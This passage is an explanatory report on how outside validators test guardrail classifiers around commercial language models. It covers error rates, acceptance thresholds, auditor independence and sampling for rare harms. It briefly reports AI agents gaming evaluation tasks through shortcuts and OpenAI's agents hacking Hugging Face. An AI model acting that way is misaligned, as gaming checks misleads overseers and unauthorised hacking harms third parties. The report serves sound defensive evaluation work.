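# Independent validation and pilot deployment of a safety layer on a commercial language model

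## What a safety overlay is and what validation has to establish

A safety overlay is a set of classifiers, rules and fallbacks around a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It is meant to block, reroute or alter unsafe exchanges without retraining the model. A classifier is a program, often a smaller language model, that scores how likely a text is to break a written policy. A fallback is what the user gets when the overlay acts, such as a refusal, a fixed message or an answer from a weaker model. Engineers mostly use the term "guardrails". *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in the model's input and output and determines whether and how to intervene.

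The base model is the model that the overlay protects. The deployer is the organisation that offers that model to users and decides whether the overlay goes live. The validator is an outside party that tests the overlay and has no stake in the result. Validation is hard mainly because harmful exchanges are rare, and the overlay must also judge all the harmless ones.

### One exchange, step by step

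Suppose someone asks a general-purpose assistant how a certain toxin affects the body. The user's message and the model's reply make up one exchange. The steps below follow the design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at the AI company Anthropic, which uses such classifiers to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

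The overlay scores the message alone before the base model writes anything, and it can block a plainly forbidden request at this stage. The toxin question passes, since students and nurses ask such things every day. The check may cover more than the typed message. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable models also cover files, search results and stored memory, so a user can be blocked because of text someone else wrote.

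The base model then produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the overlay keeps scoring as the tokens arrive. It judges the reply together with the user's question, because some harmful replies look harmless on their own. One flag cuts off the rest of the reply, so the first-stage classifier averages its scores over neighbouring tokens and reacts only to a sustained run of suspicious text, not to a single odd word.

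The first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the base model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, whereas running a large classifier over every conversation would add a lot. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a separate language model that Anthropic fine-tuned for the task. The final score is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the second classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but the user never notices it, so the deployer can set its threshold low.

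If the final score is too high, the system switches to its fallback. On the Fable models, a block can come before the reply starts or partway through it. The app may then rerun the request on a weaker model and tell the user, though it does not rerun some kinds of request.

Other overlays lack some of these parts. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), from the ride-hailing company Uber, uses one mid-sized language model to check both the message and the finished reply against a written list of what the assistant is for. An overlay can also consist of fixed rules, with no learned classifier.

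### Overlay and safety training

A base model's developer has already trained it to decline certain requests. That safety training is stored in the model's parameters, which an overlay does not change. Developers tend to treat the training and the overlay as layers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the classifiers stop attacks that might otherwise get past the model's built-in training, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model's own alignment the primary lever against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer.

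Deployers often add a safety layer because they rent a closed model that they cannot retrain. An overlay is also quicker to change. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) describes a design that keeps rules and thresholds in configuration files the deployer controls, so the deployer can revise a safeguard or swap the base model without changing the rest of the system. A deployer may also want to allow less than the developer does. Medical advice is a normal thing to ask a chatbot for, but Uber does not want it from a ride-booking assistant.

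When a model has a safety overlay, it is harder to tell which of the two produced a refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent the same 100 harmful requests to one base model behind two different guardrails. The two systems looked about equally safe, with 100 and 91 refusals. The first guardrail produced 99 of its system's 100 refusals. The second produced none, because it could not read the format of the requests, so all 91 refusals came from the base model. A guardrail's block replaces the model's reply with fixed wording, so a validator can count the two kinds of refusal separately from the stored replies alone. To learn what the overlay changes, though, the validator also has to run the base model without it on the same requests.

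Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested one rule-based overlay around five models that gave clinical advice. When the overlay could withhold a doubtful answer and hand the case to a clinician, no more than 6% of what reached users broke the safety rules, whichever model was used. Without the handoff, the figure ranged from 0% to 50% depending on the model. So even if the deployer is free to swap the base model, the old test results do not carry over to the new one, because they apply only to the combination of overlay, base model and fallback that was tested.

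### The error rates

An overlay can err by missing a harmful exchange or by acting on a harmless one. The table shows 100,000 exchanges with invented numbers.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay acts | 160 | 340 |
| Overlay does not act | 40 | 99,460 |

Prevalence is the share of all exchanges that are harmful under the written policy, here 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful exchanges that the overlay catches, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the overlay acts on, here 340 of 99,800, or about 0.34%. The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that it acts on, here 500 in 100,000, or 0.5%.

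The names for these measures vary between papers. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, uses "recall" for sensitivity, while Pal and colleagues call the miss rate the "false-approved rate" and the false positive rate the "false-blocked rate."

Of all these numbers the flag rate is the easiest to get, since nobody has to judge whether any exchange was harmful. It mixes the others together:

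flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

A much worse overlay could also have a flag rate of 0.5% if it acted on 20 of the 200 harmful exchanges and 480 harmless ones. It would miss 90% of the harmful exchanges and bother more innocent users. When harm is rare, the flag rate limits the false positive rate, because there cannot be more wrong flags than flags. But it puts no useful limit on sensitivity, which in this example could be anything from 0 to 100%.

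The distinction is unclear in published figures. Cunningham and colleagues report that 0.05% of queries in live traffic were refused, which they call the flag rate, but Anthropic's public summary gives the same figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates can match only if almost all the flagged queries were harmless.

### Four claims to test

A deployer that switches on an overlay relies on four claims: that the overlay reduces harm, that it makes the service little worse for ordinary users, that it runs reliably in production, and that it keeps working as conditions change. An overlay can meet any one of these and fail the others.

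The claim about harm is a comparison between what reaches users with and without the overlay. It cannot be a blanket promise of zero harm. For a model that can produce any finite text, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on printing certain account numbers, but nobody has one for "do not help a poisoner". The proof does not establish how often errors occur in practice, so the claim needs a number and a named kind of harm before anyone can test it.

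A safety overlay inconveniences users first through false positives, but also through delay and poor fallback responses. Reducing one of these problems can worsen another. Among the classifiers that Pal and colleagues tried, the fastest took a median of 81 milliseconds but approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests. They chose a larger one that took 95 milliseconds and approved 99–100%, although it let somewhat more hostile requests through.

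A safety layer's reliability is separate from the quality of its judgements. Uber's checks sit in the path of every message, so if they stall, the assistant stalls. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a production assistant that logs what triggered each fallback and separates infrastructure failures, such as timeouts, from policy failures. Without that log, fallbacks caused by server trouble could be mistaken for strict moderation.

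The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that safeguards strong enough at launch may not stay so as new jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) develop, and it asks developers to plan regular reassessments. Safeguards may also become less effective as users bring new topics and the base model gets updates. Probes are especially vulnerable to updates because they depend on the model's internal numbers. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes that stay the same while the model under them changes. Repeating part or all of the validation after any of these changes is called revalidation.

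### Validation, verification and benchmark scores

Verification checks whether the builders made the overlay to its specification. Validation checks whether it achieves its purpose in the setting where the deployer will use it. The *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction and adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowing the use case and the context. The definitions are not quite settled. With its August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, NIST was still asking for comments on how to define both terms for AI.

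The clinical overlay of Wu and colleagues illustrates the difference between verification and validation. In a further test on 2,935 scenarios from three hospital sites, with the handoff switched on, none of the output that reached users broke the overlay's rules. An emergency physician then reviewed 50 of the cases without knowing the overlay's decisions. Of the 30 answers that the overlay had allowed, the physician rated 5 as potentially harmful, 2 of them catastrophically so. These 5 contained mistakes of clinical reasoning, such as a misread lab result, for which the overlay had no rule. The 20 answers that the overlay had intercepted were harmless, but all of them lacked critical information because the fallback only told the patient to consult a provider. One reviewer and 50 cases are too few to estimate the rate of harmful answers precisely (the 95% interval for 5 in 30 is 7% to 34%),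 but the review shows that an overlay can follow its rules perfectly and still let potentially harmful advice through.

A benchmark score is a result on a fixed public test set. It lets a deployer compare products, but someone else chose the mix of exchanges and often the threshold. The usual headline number is F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are right (32% in the table above). Choosing by F1 can hide a large difference between detectors. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares two whose F1 scores on harmful requests are almost equal, 88.8% and 88.5%. With each threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the first detector catches 78.6% of the harmful ones and the second catches 46.6%.

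The share of harmful exchanges in the test data matters as much as the threshold. *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish-language safety classifiers, used two test sets, one 43.7% harmful and the other 100%. Detectors that flag broadly do well on sets like these. On real user traffic, where perhaps a few percent of messages were harmful, one such detector had a precision of 11.4%, so almost nine in ten of its flags were wrong. The test-set results are correct for those sets, but only the result on user traffic resembles what a deployer will see.

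### The order of stages

Validation usually starts with evidence that is cheap and safe to gather and moves towards evidence whose collection puts real users at some risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general engineering text, gives much the same sequence for automated control systems. For an overlay, the sequence is roughly as follows.

1. Offline tests, on labelled conversations and on attacks by testers: can the overlay tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones when somebody already knows the right answer?
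2. Replay, which feeds it recorded conversations: what would it have done with the deployer's own past traffic?
3. Shadow run, in which it processes live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them: how often would it step in today, and can it keep up?
4. Pilot, a limited live deployment with limits and stopping rules set beforehand: what happens to real users when it does act?
5. Wider rollout, with monitoring: do the pilot's results hold for everybody else, and for how long?

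Deployers sometimes merge replay into the offline tests or skip it. Skipping the shadow run seems riskier than skipping replay, judging by a neighbouring field. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software updates for robots and similar agents first in isolation and then in shadow. The shadow stage found an average of 17 more cases of behaviour drifting from policy per experimental run, and exposed a fault in how the software retried failed actions that the isolated tests had missed every time. Uber used its shadow period partly to find legitimate requests that the written list had left out.

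The pilot comes late because it is the first stage at which a wrong decision reaches a user. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests sending perhaps a tenth of live traffic to the new version while the old one serves the rest, with automatic rollback if the results get worse. For riskier uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a shadow run first. For features that directly influence what users do, it recommends a limited rollout with stopping criteria and a count of both near misses and incidents.

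## Written claims, acceptance thresholds and the independence of the validator

Before any of these stages begins, the deployer has to write down what the overlay is supposed to achieve. Otherwise the validator has nothing to compare the results with, and the deployer can call almost any result a success.

The AI Security Institute's principles break this work into five steps, and an accompanying template turns them into questions for the developer. The institute wrote both documents for companies that build the most capable models, and they cover only misuse, meaning deliberate attempts to get harmful help. With some additions, the steps also work for a smaller overlay.

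### The five steps applied to a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank rents a language model for a chatbot that answers customers' questions about accounts and payments, and adds a safety layer to the model. The bank's policy reads, "Customers may not use the assistant for fraud." The bank and its numbers are invented.

The first step is to state what the safeguards must do. The policy is a rule for customers, so nobody can test an overlay against it. The institute recommends turning such a rule into a requirement on the safeguards, which in this case is that they must prevent customers from using the assistant for fraud. It also recommends naming any assumptions and the threat actors (the people the safeguards have to stop). This does not define help with fraud or set how often the overlay may fail, so the bank adds a definition, a population and acceptance thresholds, which are values that the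 measurements must meet for rollout to go ahead.

| Part of the requirement | The bank's wording |
|---|---|
| Harm | A reply with a script, document or step that someone could use to deceive the bank or another person |
| Population | Text chats in English with logged-in personal customers |
| Threat actor | A customer with one verified account, no technical training and two hours to spend |
| Threshold for sensitivity | The overlay catches at least 90% of harmful exchanges, going by the lower end of the 95% interval |
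| Threshold for attacks | At most 1 in 20 testers who fit the description above gets a harmful reply |
| Threshold for false positives | The overlay acts on at most 0.3% of harmless exchanges, and on at most 2% of those in which a customer reports a scam |

Scam victims have a separate limit because they use much the same words as fraudsters. If their exchanges make up one in a thousand harmless exchanges, the overlay could block all of them and use only a third of the 0.3% allowance.

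Under this definition of harm, the overlay gets no credit for blocking an exchange in which the base model has already refused a fraudster's request, because the exchange contains no harmful reply.

In the second step, the bank lists its safeguards, which the institute divides into three types. System safeguards, such as the classifiers and fallback message, limit what a person can get out of the system. Access safeguards, such as the bank's login check and its rule of suspending accounts after repeated flags, keep people out of the system. Maintenance safeguards, such as a weekly review of missed cases, keep the others effective over time. The validator uses the list to see which safeguards a test covers. If the bank exempts the testers' accounts from suspension, for example, the test will not cover the suspension rule.

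The third step is to gather and document evidence, such as results from testers' attacks, automated attacks and existing datasets. Testers can attack all the safeguards together or one at a time. The institute considers third parties important here, either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.

The fourth step is to plan regular reassessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every audit conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety configuration, and lapse when any of them materially changes. The bank might treat a new base model, a changed classifier setting or a launch in a second language as a material change, and repeat the tests every six months even if none of these occurs.

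Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why. The institute sees value in letting outsiders criticise this justification and in publishing it, redacted if necessary. Its later post *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that thresholds on measured effectiveness make such decisions transparent. The post also presents an example safety case, which is a structured argument from test results to an estimate of risk.

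The five steps do not set the thresholds, so a bank could follow all of them and still choose an easy target. It has to explain why catching 90% of harmful exchanges is enough. With 200,000 chats a month and a prevalence of 0.05%, there would be 100 harmful exchanges, and an overlay that only just met the threshold would let 10 of them through. The bank's fraud department can judge whether 10 a month is acceptable much more easily than it can judge whether the overlay is "robust".

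### Fixing the plan before the results

Anyone who tests an overlay makes dozens of small decisions, such as how to count a half-useful reply, whether to drop conversations on which the reviewers disagreed, and which weeks of traffic to use. Each option is usually defensible. People who already know the results tend to find the option that lets the overlay pass more convincing, even if they are honest.

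Suppose an inadequate overlay has a 5% chance of passing any single analysis by luck. If the analyst can try five independent analyses and report the best, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real increase is smaller.

The remedy is preregistration: recording the questions, metrics and success criteria before anyone knows the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for AI audits, following the practice in the sciences. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI bodies, also recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring in advance and record any later changes to the procedure, the reasons for them and their effect on the results. The guide does not cover safeguard tests, but this advice applies to them too.

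For the bank, the plan would contain the requirement in the table, the sampling method, the labelling instructions, the rule for disputed labels, the permitted reasons for excluding an exchange and when data collection stops. It must also state the classifier's own cut-off, the score above which it flags an exchange. If the bank picks the cut-off that does best on the test data, the overlay will look better on that data than it will in use. The acceptance thresholds also determine how many exchanges the validator needs. A dated copy of the plan, held by someone outside the project, is enough to show later that nobody changed it.

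Evaluators can make some judgements only after seeing the results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that would take a human roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR was right to exclude them, but readers need to see a decision that roughly halves the result, along with both numbers.

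Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected, which seems to conflict with a fixed plan. The validator can mostly avoid this conflict by running the registered test unchanged and reporting everything else separately. It seems reasonable to let these unplanned findings count against the overlay but not in its favour. A validator who finds a serious gap should be able to hold up a rollout, but an unplanned favourable result should not make up for a missed threshold.

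### When the overlay misses a threshold

If the overlay misses a threshold, the validator reports the miss against the original threshold. Before reporting it, the validator should check that the overlay was running, that it was the right version, and that the labels were correct. The validator has to make the same checks after a pass. If the validator rechecks only failures, errors that helped the overlay stay in the results.

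Sometimes an overlay misses a threshold because there is too little evidence. Suppose the bank's overlay catches 182 of 200 harmful exchanges, or 91%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%, so the overlay has not met a requirement that the lower end reach 90%. The validator can collect more exchanges if the plan allowed for it. Otherwise, the validator should report the result as "not shown", rather than as a pass or a proven failure.

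The bank then has several options. It can repair the overlay and have the validator test it again on fresh exchanges, because an overlay adjusted to the old failures will do well on the old set. It can restrict the launch, for example to customers who ask about opening hours and card deliveries, though this also needs a new test if the bank chose the restriction after seeing where the overlay did well. Or it can launch anyway, with a named executive signing the reasons. If the bank concludes that 85% would have been good enough, that is a new requirement that needs its own justification, and the report on the first round still records a miss. The deployer decides on rollout, and the validator makes clear what the deployer is accepting.

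### Who pays

A validator's independence depends as much on its contract as on the character of the people involved. Companies usually negotiate these contracts in private, but OpenAI has published excerpts from its own in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, and states that this compensation never depends on the results.

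Brundage and colleagues consider that condition necessary but insufficient, since an assessor may still suspect that the next contract, or continued access, depends on a favourable finding. They want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client, and mention that other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They also cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that do AI assessments, so they stand to benefit if the business grows, but here they argue for limits on it.

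METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies, but it does use large amounts of free access to their models. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, also refuses cash from the leading developers but accepts credits for using their models. Free access makes an evaluator less dependent on a developer than a salary would, but the evaluator still needs that access for most of its work.

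Few validators of ordinary commercial overlays can fund their work through donations. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. A bank could approximate Brundage's rule by having its audit committee, rather than the team that built the chatbot, choose the validator and pay it a fixed fee.

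### Who chooses the tests

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts third-party assessments by their purpose:

- **Confirmation** examines the developer's own work. The assessor re-runs its tests, reviews its methods or follows its argument from the evidence to the conclusion.
- **Robustness** assessments use methods that the assessor has chosen, including attacks on the safeguards.
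- **Supplementation** lends the developer expertise or staff that it lacks.

Re-running the bank's labelled test would be confirmation. It could expose mistakes in the bank's scoring, but it would miss anything the bank's choice of conversations left out. A validator who wrote new conversations would be testing robustness. A fraud specialist who helped the bank write its test set would be supplementing the bank's team, and should not then validate the result.

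The developers' forum and the auditors disagree about how independent of the company an assessor must be. The forum accepts that people within the company can carry out open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the teams responsible. Brundage and colleagues do not regard internal audit departments as independent enough to give credible assurance on their own. They also want auditors to define the metrics and success criteria instead of checking an approach that the company selected. They cite AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, released in December 2025 with contributions from METR.

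Taken literally, that would stop the bank from setting its own 90% threshold. A workable arrangement would let the bank state how much harm it will tolerate, and let the validator decide how to measure that harm and say publicly if the threshold is too lax.

### Who may publish, and who can veto

Under OpenAI's contract terms, assessors must get written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published excerpt doesn't limit the grounds for refusal, so the approval requirement is legally a veto. The terms also treat the outputs of unreleased models, and the assessor's own work based on them, as OpenAI's confidential information. Once a model is public, assessors can publish their findings on the released version without approval, but this is of limited help to the public because OpenAI has already decided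 to release the model.

SecureBio, which assesses biological risks and follows AEF-1, does not let developers redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. When SecureBio itself withholds something, it discloses whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control.

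Even so, METR admits that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for its candour. But it is one of the most financially independent evaluators, and if good relations with the companies affected its choices, they will probably affect those of a firm that depends on fees.

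A company can also exercise a veto earlier, by limiting the scope of the work. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from some 1,300 transcripts, but according to MINT Research, the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. A company can also grade the results itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Google DeepMind let unnamed outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro choose their methods, but DeepMind's own staff then rated the severity of the outputs and wrote the reports.

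A fair contract would give the bank perhaps ten working days to mark factual errors and genuine secrets in the draft, but would not let it delete a result. The validator would print the bank's objections next to the findings and say where something is missing.

### What the validator needs access to

A validator of the bank's overlay needs at least the following.

- **The system with the overlay on and off.** The difference between the two runs is the overlay's contribution. OpenAI has given testers in biology and cybersecurity models both with and without safety mitigations.
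- **Raw scores.** A bare decision to flag or pass shows how the overlay performs at one cut-off. From the scores, the validator can work out what any other cut-off would have done, and how many exchanges only just passed.
- **Logs.** These show which component acted, when, and what triggered each fallback.
- **Version identifiers** for the overlay, the base model, the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) and the settings. Without them nobody can confirm that the tested system is the one that customers use.
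- **The full policy text**, including the instructions to labellers. Two people with only the one-line policy on fraud would label many conversations differently.

Time and query limits also matter. The Future of Life Institute reports that the longest continuous access OpenAI gave for testing before a release was between two and three weeks, and the longest Google DeepMind gave was between three and five weeks.

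The contract should also protect the validator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists legal protection among the four subjects an access agreement should cover, along with access rights, information security and the evaluator's independence. If the deployer withholds some access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues advise auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, a validator who was not allowed to test the system with the overlay off should not credit the overlay with any of the system's refusals.

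### The deployer's objections

Privacy is the bank's most serious objection, since its logs contain customers' names, balances and troubles. The validator can work on the bank's machines while the bank records all activity and forbids copies off site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes such measures but warns that too much control over the evaluator's notes and records can undermine independence. As a compromise, the bank could keep the conversations on site and let the validator take out counts, code and notes after a check for personal data.

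Trade secrets are easier to deal with, because other industries have long shared theirs with auditors under non-disclosure agreements. Protecting them still takes work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, giving each unreleased model an animal codename, and letting only the researchers on an evaluation see that model's outputs. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors only the information they need, which is sensible as long as the developer does not decide alone what that is.

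Validators also need to keep their test questions secret. A deployer that sees the questions can tune the overlay to them, even unintentionally, which would make the next test worthless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy". The simplest protection is for the deployer to promise not to store or analyse the test inputs.

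There is also a technical solution. In August 2026 AVERI and Google reported a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. According to MINT Research, both sides approved the code before the encrypted questions and model went into the enclave. Google never saw the questions, and AVERI never saw the model's parameters. The extra computing cost was under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. The protection was incomplete because the parties could not inspect all the code and Google's own services were used to verify the enclave. For now, the method is probably excessive for a bank's overlay, and a contract is enough.

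A published report can give the thresholds, sample sizes, error rates and verdict without describing any attack. This addresses the last objection, that publication would help attackers. A detailed account of a working attack certainly could help them, but the validator can send those details to the deployer alone. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, takes maximum transparency as the default, with enough disclosure for readers to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation. An overlay's safety should not depend on keeping its miss rate secret, because attackers can measure that rate themselves.

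### Legal requirements in late 2026

Few rules require outside assessment of safeguards, and the main ones concern the developers of the most capable models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, signatories must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time, including access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. Signatories are exempt from the outside assessment if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. In mid-2026 the EU had still not settled who counts as qualified and independent, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on that question. A draft EU regulation would let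 the Commission itself examine model weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

In the United States, Illinois passed a law in July 2026, SB 315, that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year and publish summaries, starting on January 1, 2028. Companies have also made voluntary commitments, some of them loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to outside stress tests of its safeguards, which applies only if OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants them.

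None of this requires a bank that rents a model to have its overlay validated. Sector rules may require validation, as with software that counts as a medical device, and so may a contract with a customer or an insurer.

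## Rare harms, sample sizes and imperfect graders

A threshold such as "catches at least 90% of harmful exchanges" is hard to check because live traffic may contain very few harmful exchanges, and nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

### A million conversations

Suppose an overlay handles a million single-exchange conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The overlay has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

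| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay acts | 95 | 5,000 | 5,095 |
| Overlay does not act | 5 | 994,900 | 994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 flags (1.9%) are correct, so the overlay interrupts about 53 harmless conversations for each harmful one it stops. Most flags are wrong because harmful conversations are so rare. If 1 conversation in 100 were harmful, about two thirds of the same overlay's flags would be correct. For half to be correct at 1 in 10,000, the overlay could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless conversation in 10,500.

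Prevalence this low does occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Such messages don't break a policy, but an overlay that routes these users to help has the same problem of low prevalence. OpenAI accepts some false positives to detect a useful share of cases, and warns that small differences in measurement can change its reported numbers significantly.

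Low precision alone is not a reason to reject an overlay. The 5,000 false alarms affect one harmless conversation in 200. That rate may be tolerable if the affected users get an answer from a slightly weaker model, but not if their accounts are suspended.

### The misses nobody sees

Reviewers can count the false alarms by reading the flags. The five misses are somewhere among the 994,905 conversations that the overlay let through.

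Say reviewers read 3,000 of these at random and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that one random conversation is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,000 conversations the bound is 0.1%, or about 995 misses in 994,905. An overlay that caught 95 harmful conversations and missed 995 would have a sensitivity of 9%. The clean review is therefore consistent with either an excellent overlay or a nearly useless one.

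The overlay had missed only five harmful conversations, so the reviewers had a 98.5% chance of finding none of them. If it had missed 95, and so caught only half of the harm, they would still have had a 75% chance of finding none. To rule out a sensitivity below 90%, they would need to read about 250,000 conversations without finding a miss. That would take over 4,000 hours at one minute each, and they would probably find at least one of the five actual misses.

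Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is, because 3/*n* is an upper limit, not an estimate.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a flawed system would pass a test with no failures by luck. On a test of 520 prompts, the size of one popular public set, a system that fails once in 100 prompts would do so 0.5% of the time. The figure rises to 59% for a system that fails once in 1,000 prompts and 95% for one that fails once in 10,000. A result of no failures on such a test is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Kaur argues that, for the rarest harms, developers should stop asking for bigger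 benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Deployers usually know most about the conversations their overlay flagged, because staff check the flags and users appeal against them. Sensitivity calculated from those records is much too high. If staff read all 5,095 flags, confirm 95 catches and hear of one miss through a complaint, the apparent sensitivity is 99%.

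Medical researchers call this error "verification bias". Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, illustrate it with an invented cancer scan of 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if cancer is as common in the patients who had no biopsy as in biopsied patients with the same scan result, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

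A validator can scale up in the same way, but when reviewers find few misses, one more or one fewer can change the result substantially. In the scan example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. The overlay's estimate changes far more. It is 22% if the reviewers find one harmful conversation among their 3,000, because that one stands for about 332 misses, and 100% if they find none. Neither estimate is worth publishing without a confidence interval.

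### Sampling where misses are likely

Misses are probably more common just below the overlay's cut-off score than among low-scoring conversations, such as requests for recipes. The validator can therefore use stratified sampling, which means dividing the unflagged conversations into bands by score, reading a larger share of the high-scoring band, and weighting each conversation to correct for the uneven selection.

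Suppose 20,000 unflagged conversations scored just under the cut-off, and four of the five misses are among them. If the reviewers take 2,000 of their 3,000 readings from this band and the rest from the other 974,905 conversations, their chance of seeing at least one miss rises from 1.5% to 34%. A miss found in the band counts as 10, because they read a tenth of it, while a miss found elsewhere counts as about 975.

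The image-sharing company Pinterest has used a more refined version daily for over a year to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how an item's chance of selection rises with both its views and its risk score. For the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. Every item keeps some chance of selection, however low its score, because weighting cannot correct for items that could never be selected.

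Favoring high-scoring items too strongly can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selection in proportion to the score made the interval 46% narrower. Selection in proportion to the fourth power of the score made it almost three times as wide again, because a few low-scoring items carried very large weights.

Even if a sample of 1,000 conversations that the overlay scored low contains no harm, the overlay could still have missed up to about 2,900 harmful ones, roughly three times as many as the plain random sample allowed. And if the overlay never learned to recognise some kind of harm, it will give those conversations low scores, so sampling by its scores works worst for the kinds of harm it misses most. Sampling by scores from an unrelated classifier would help.

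### Planting known cases

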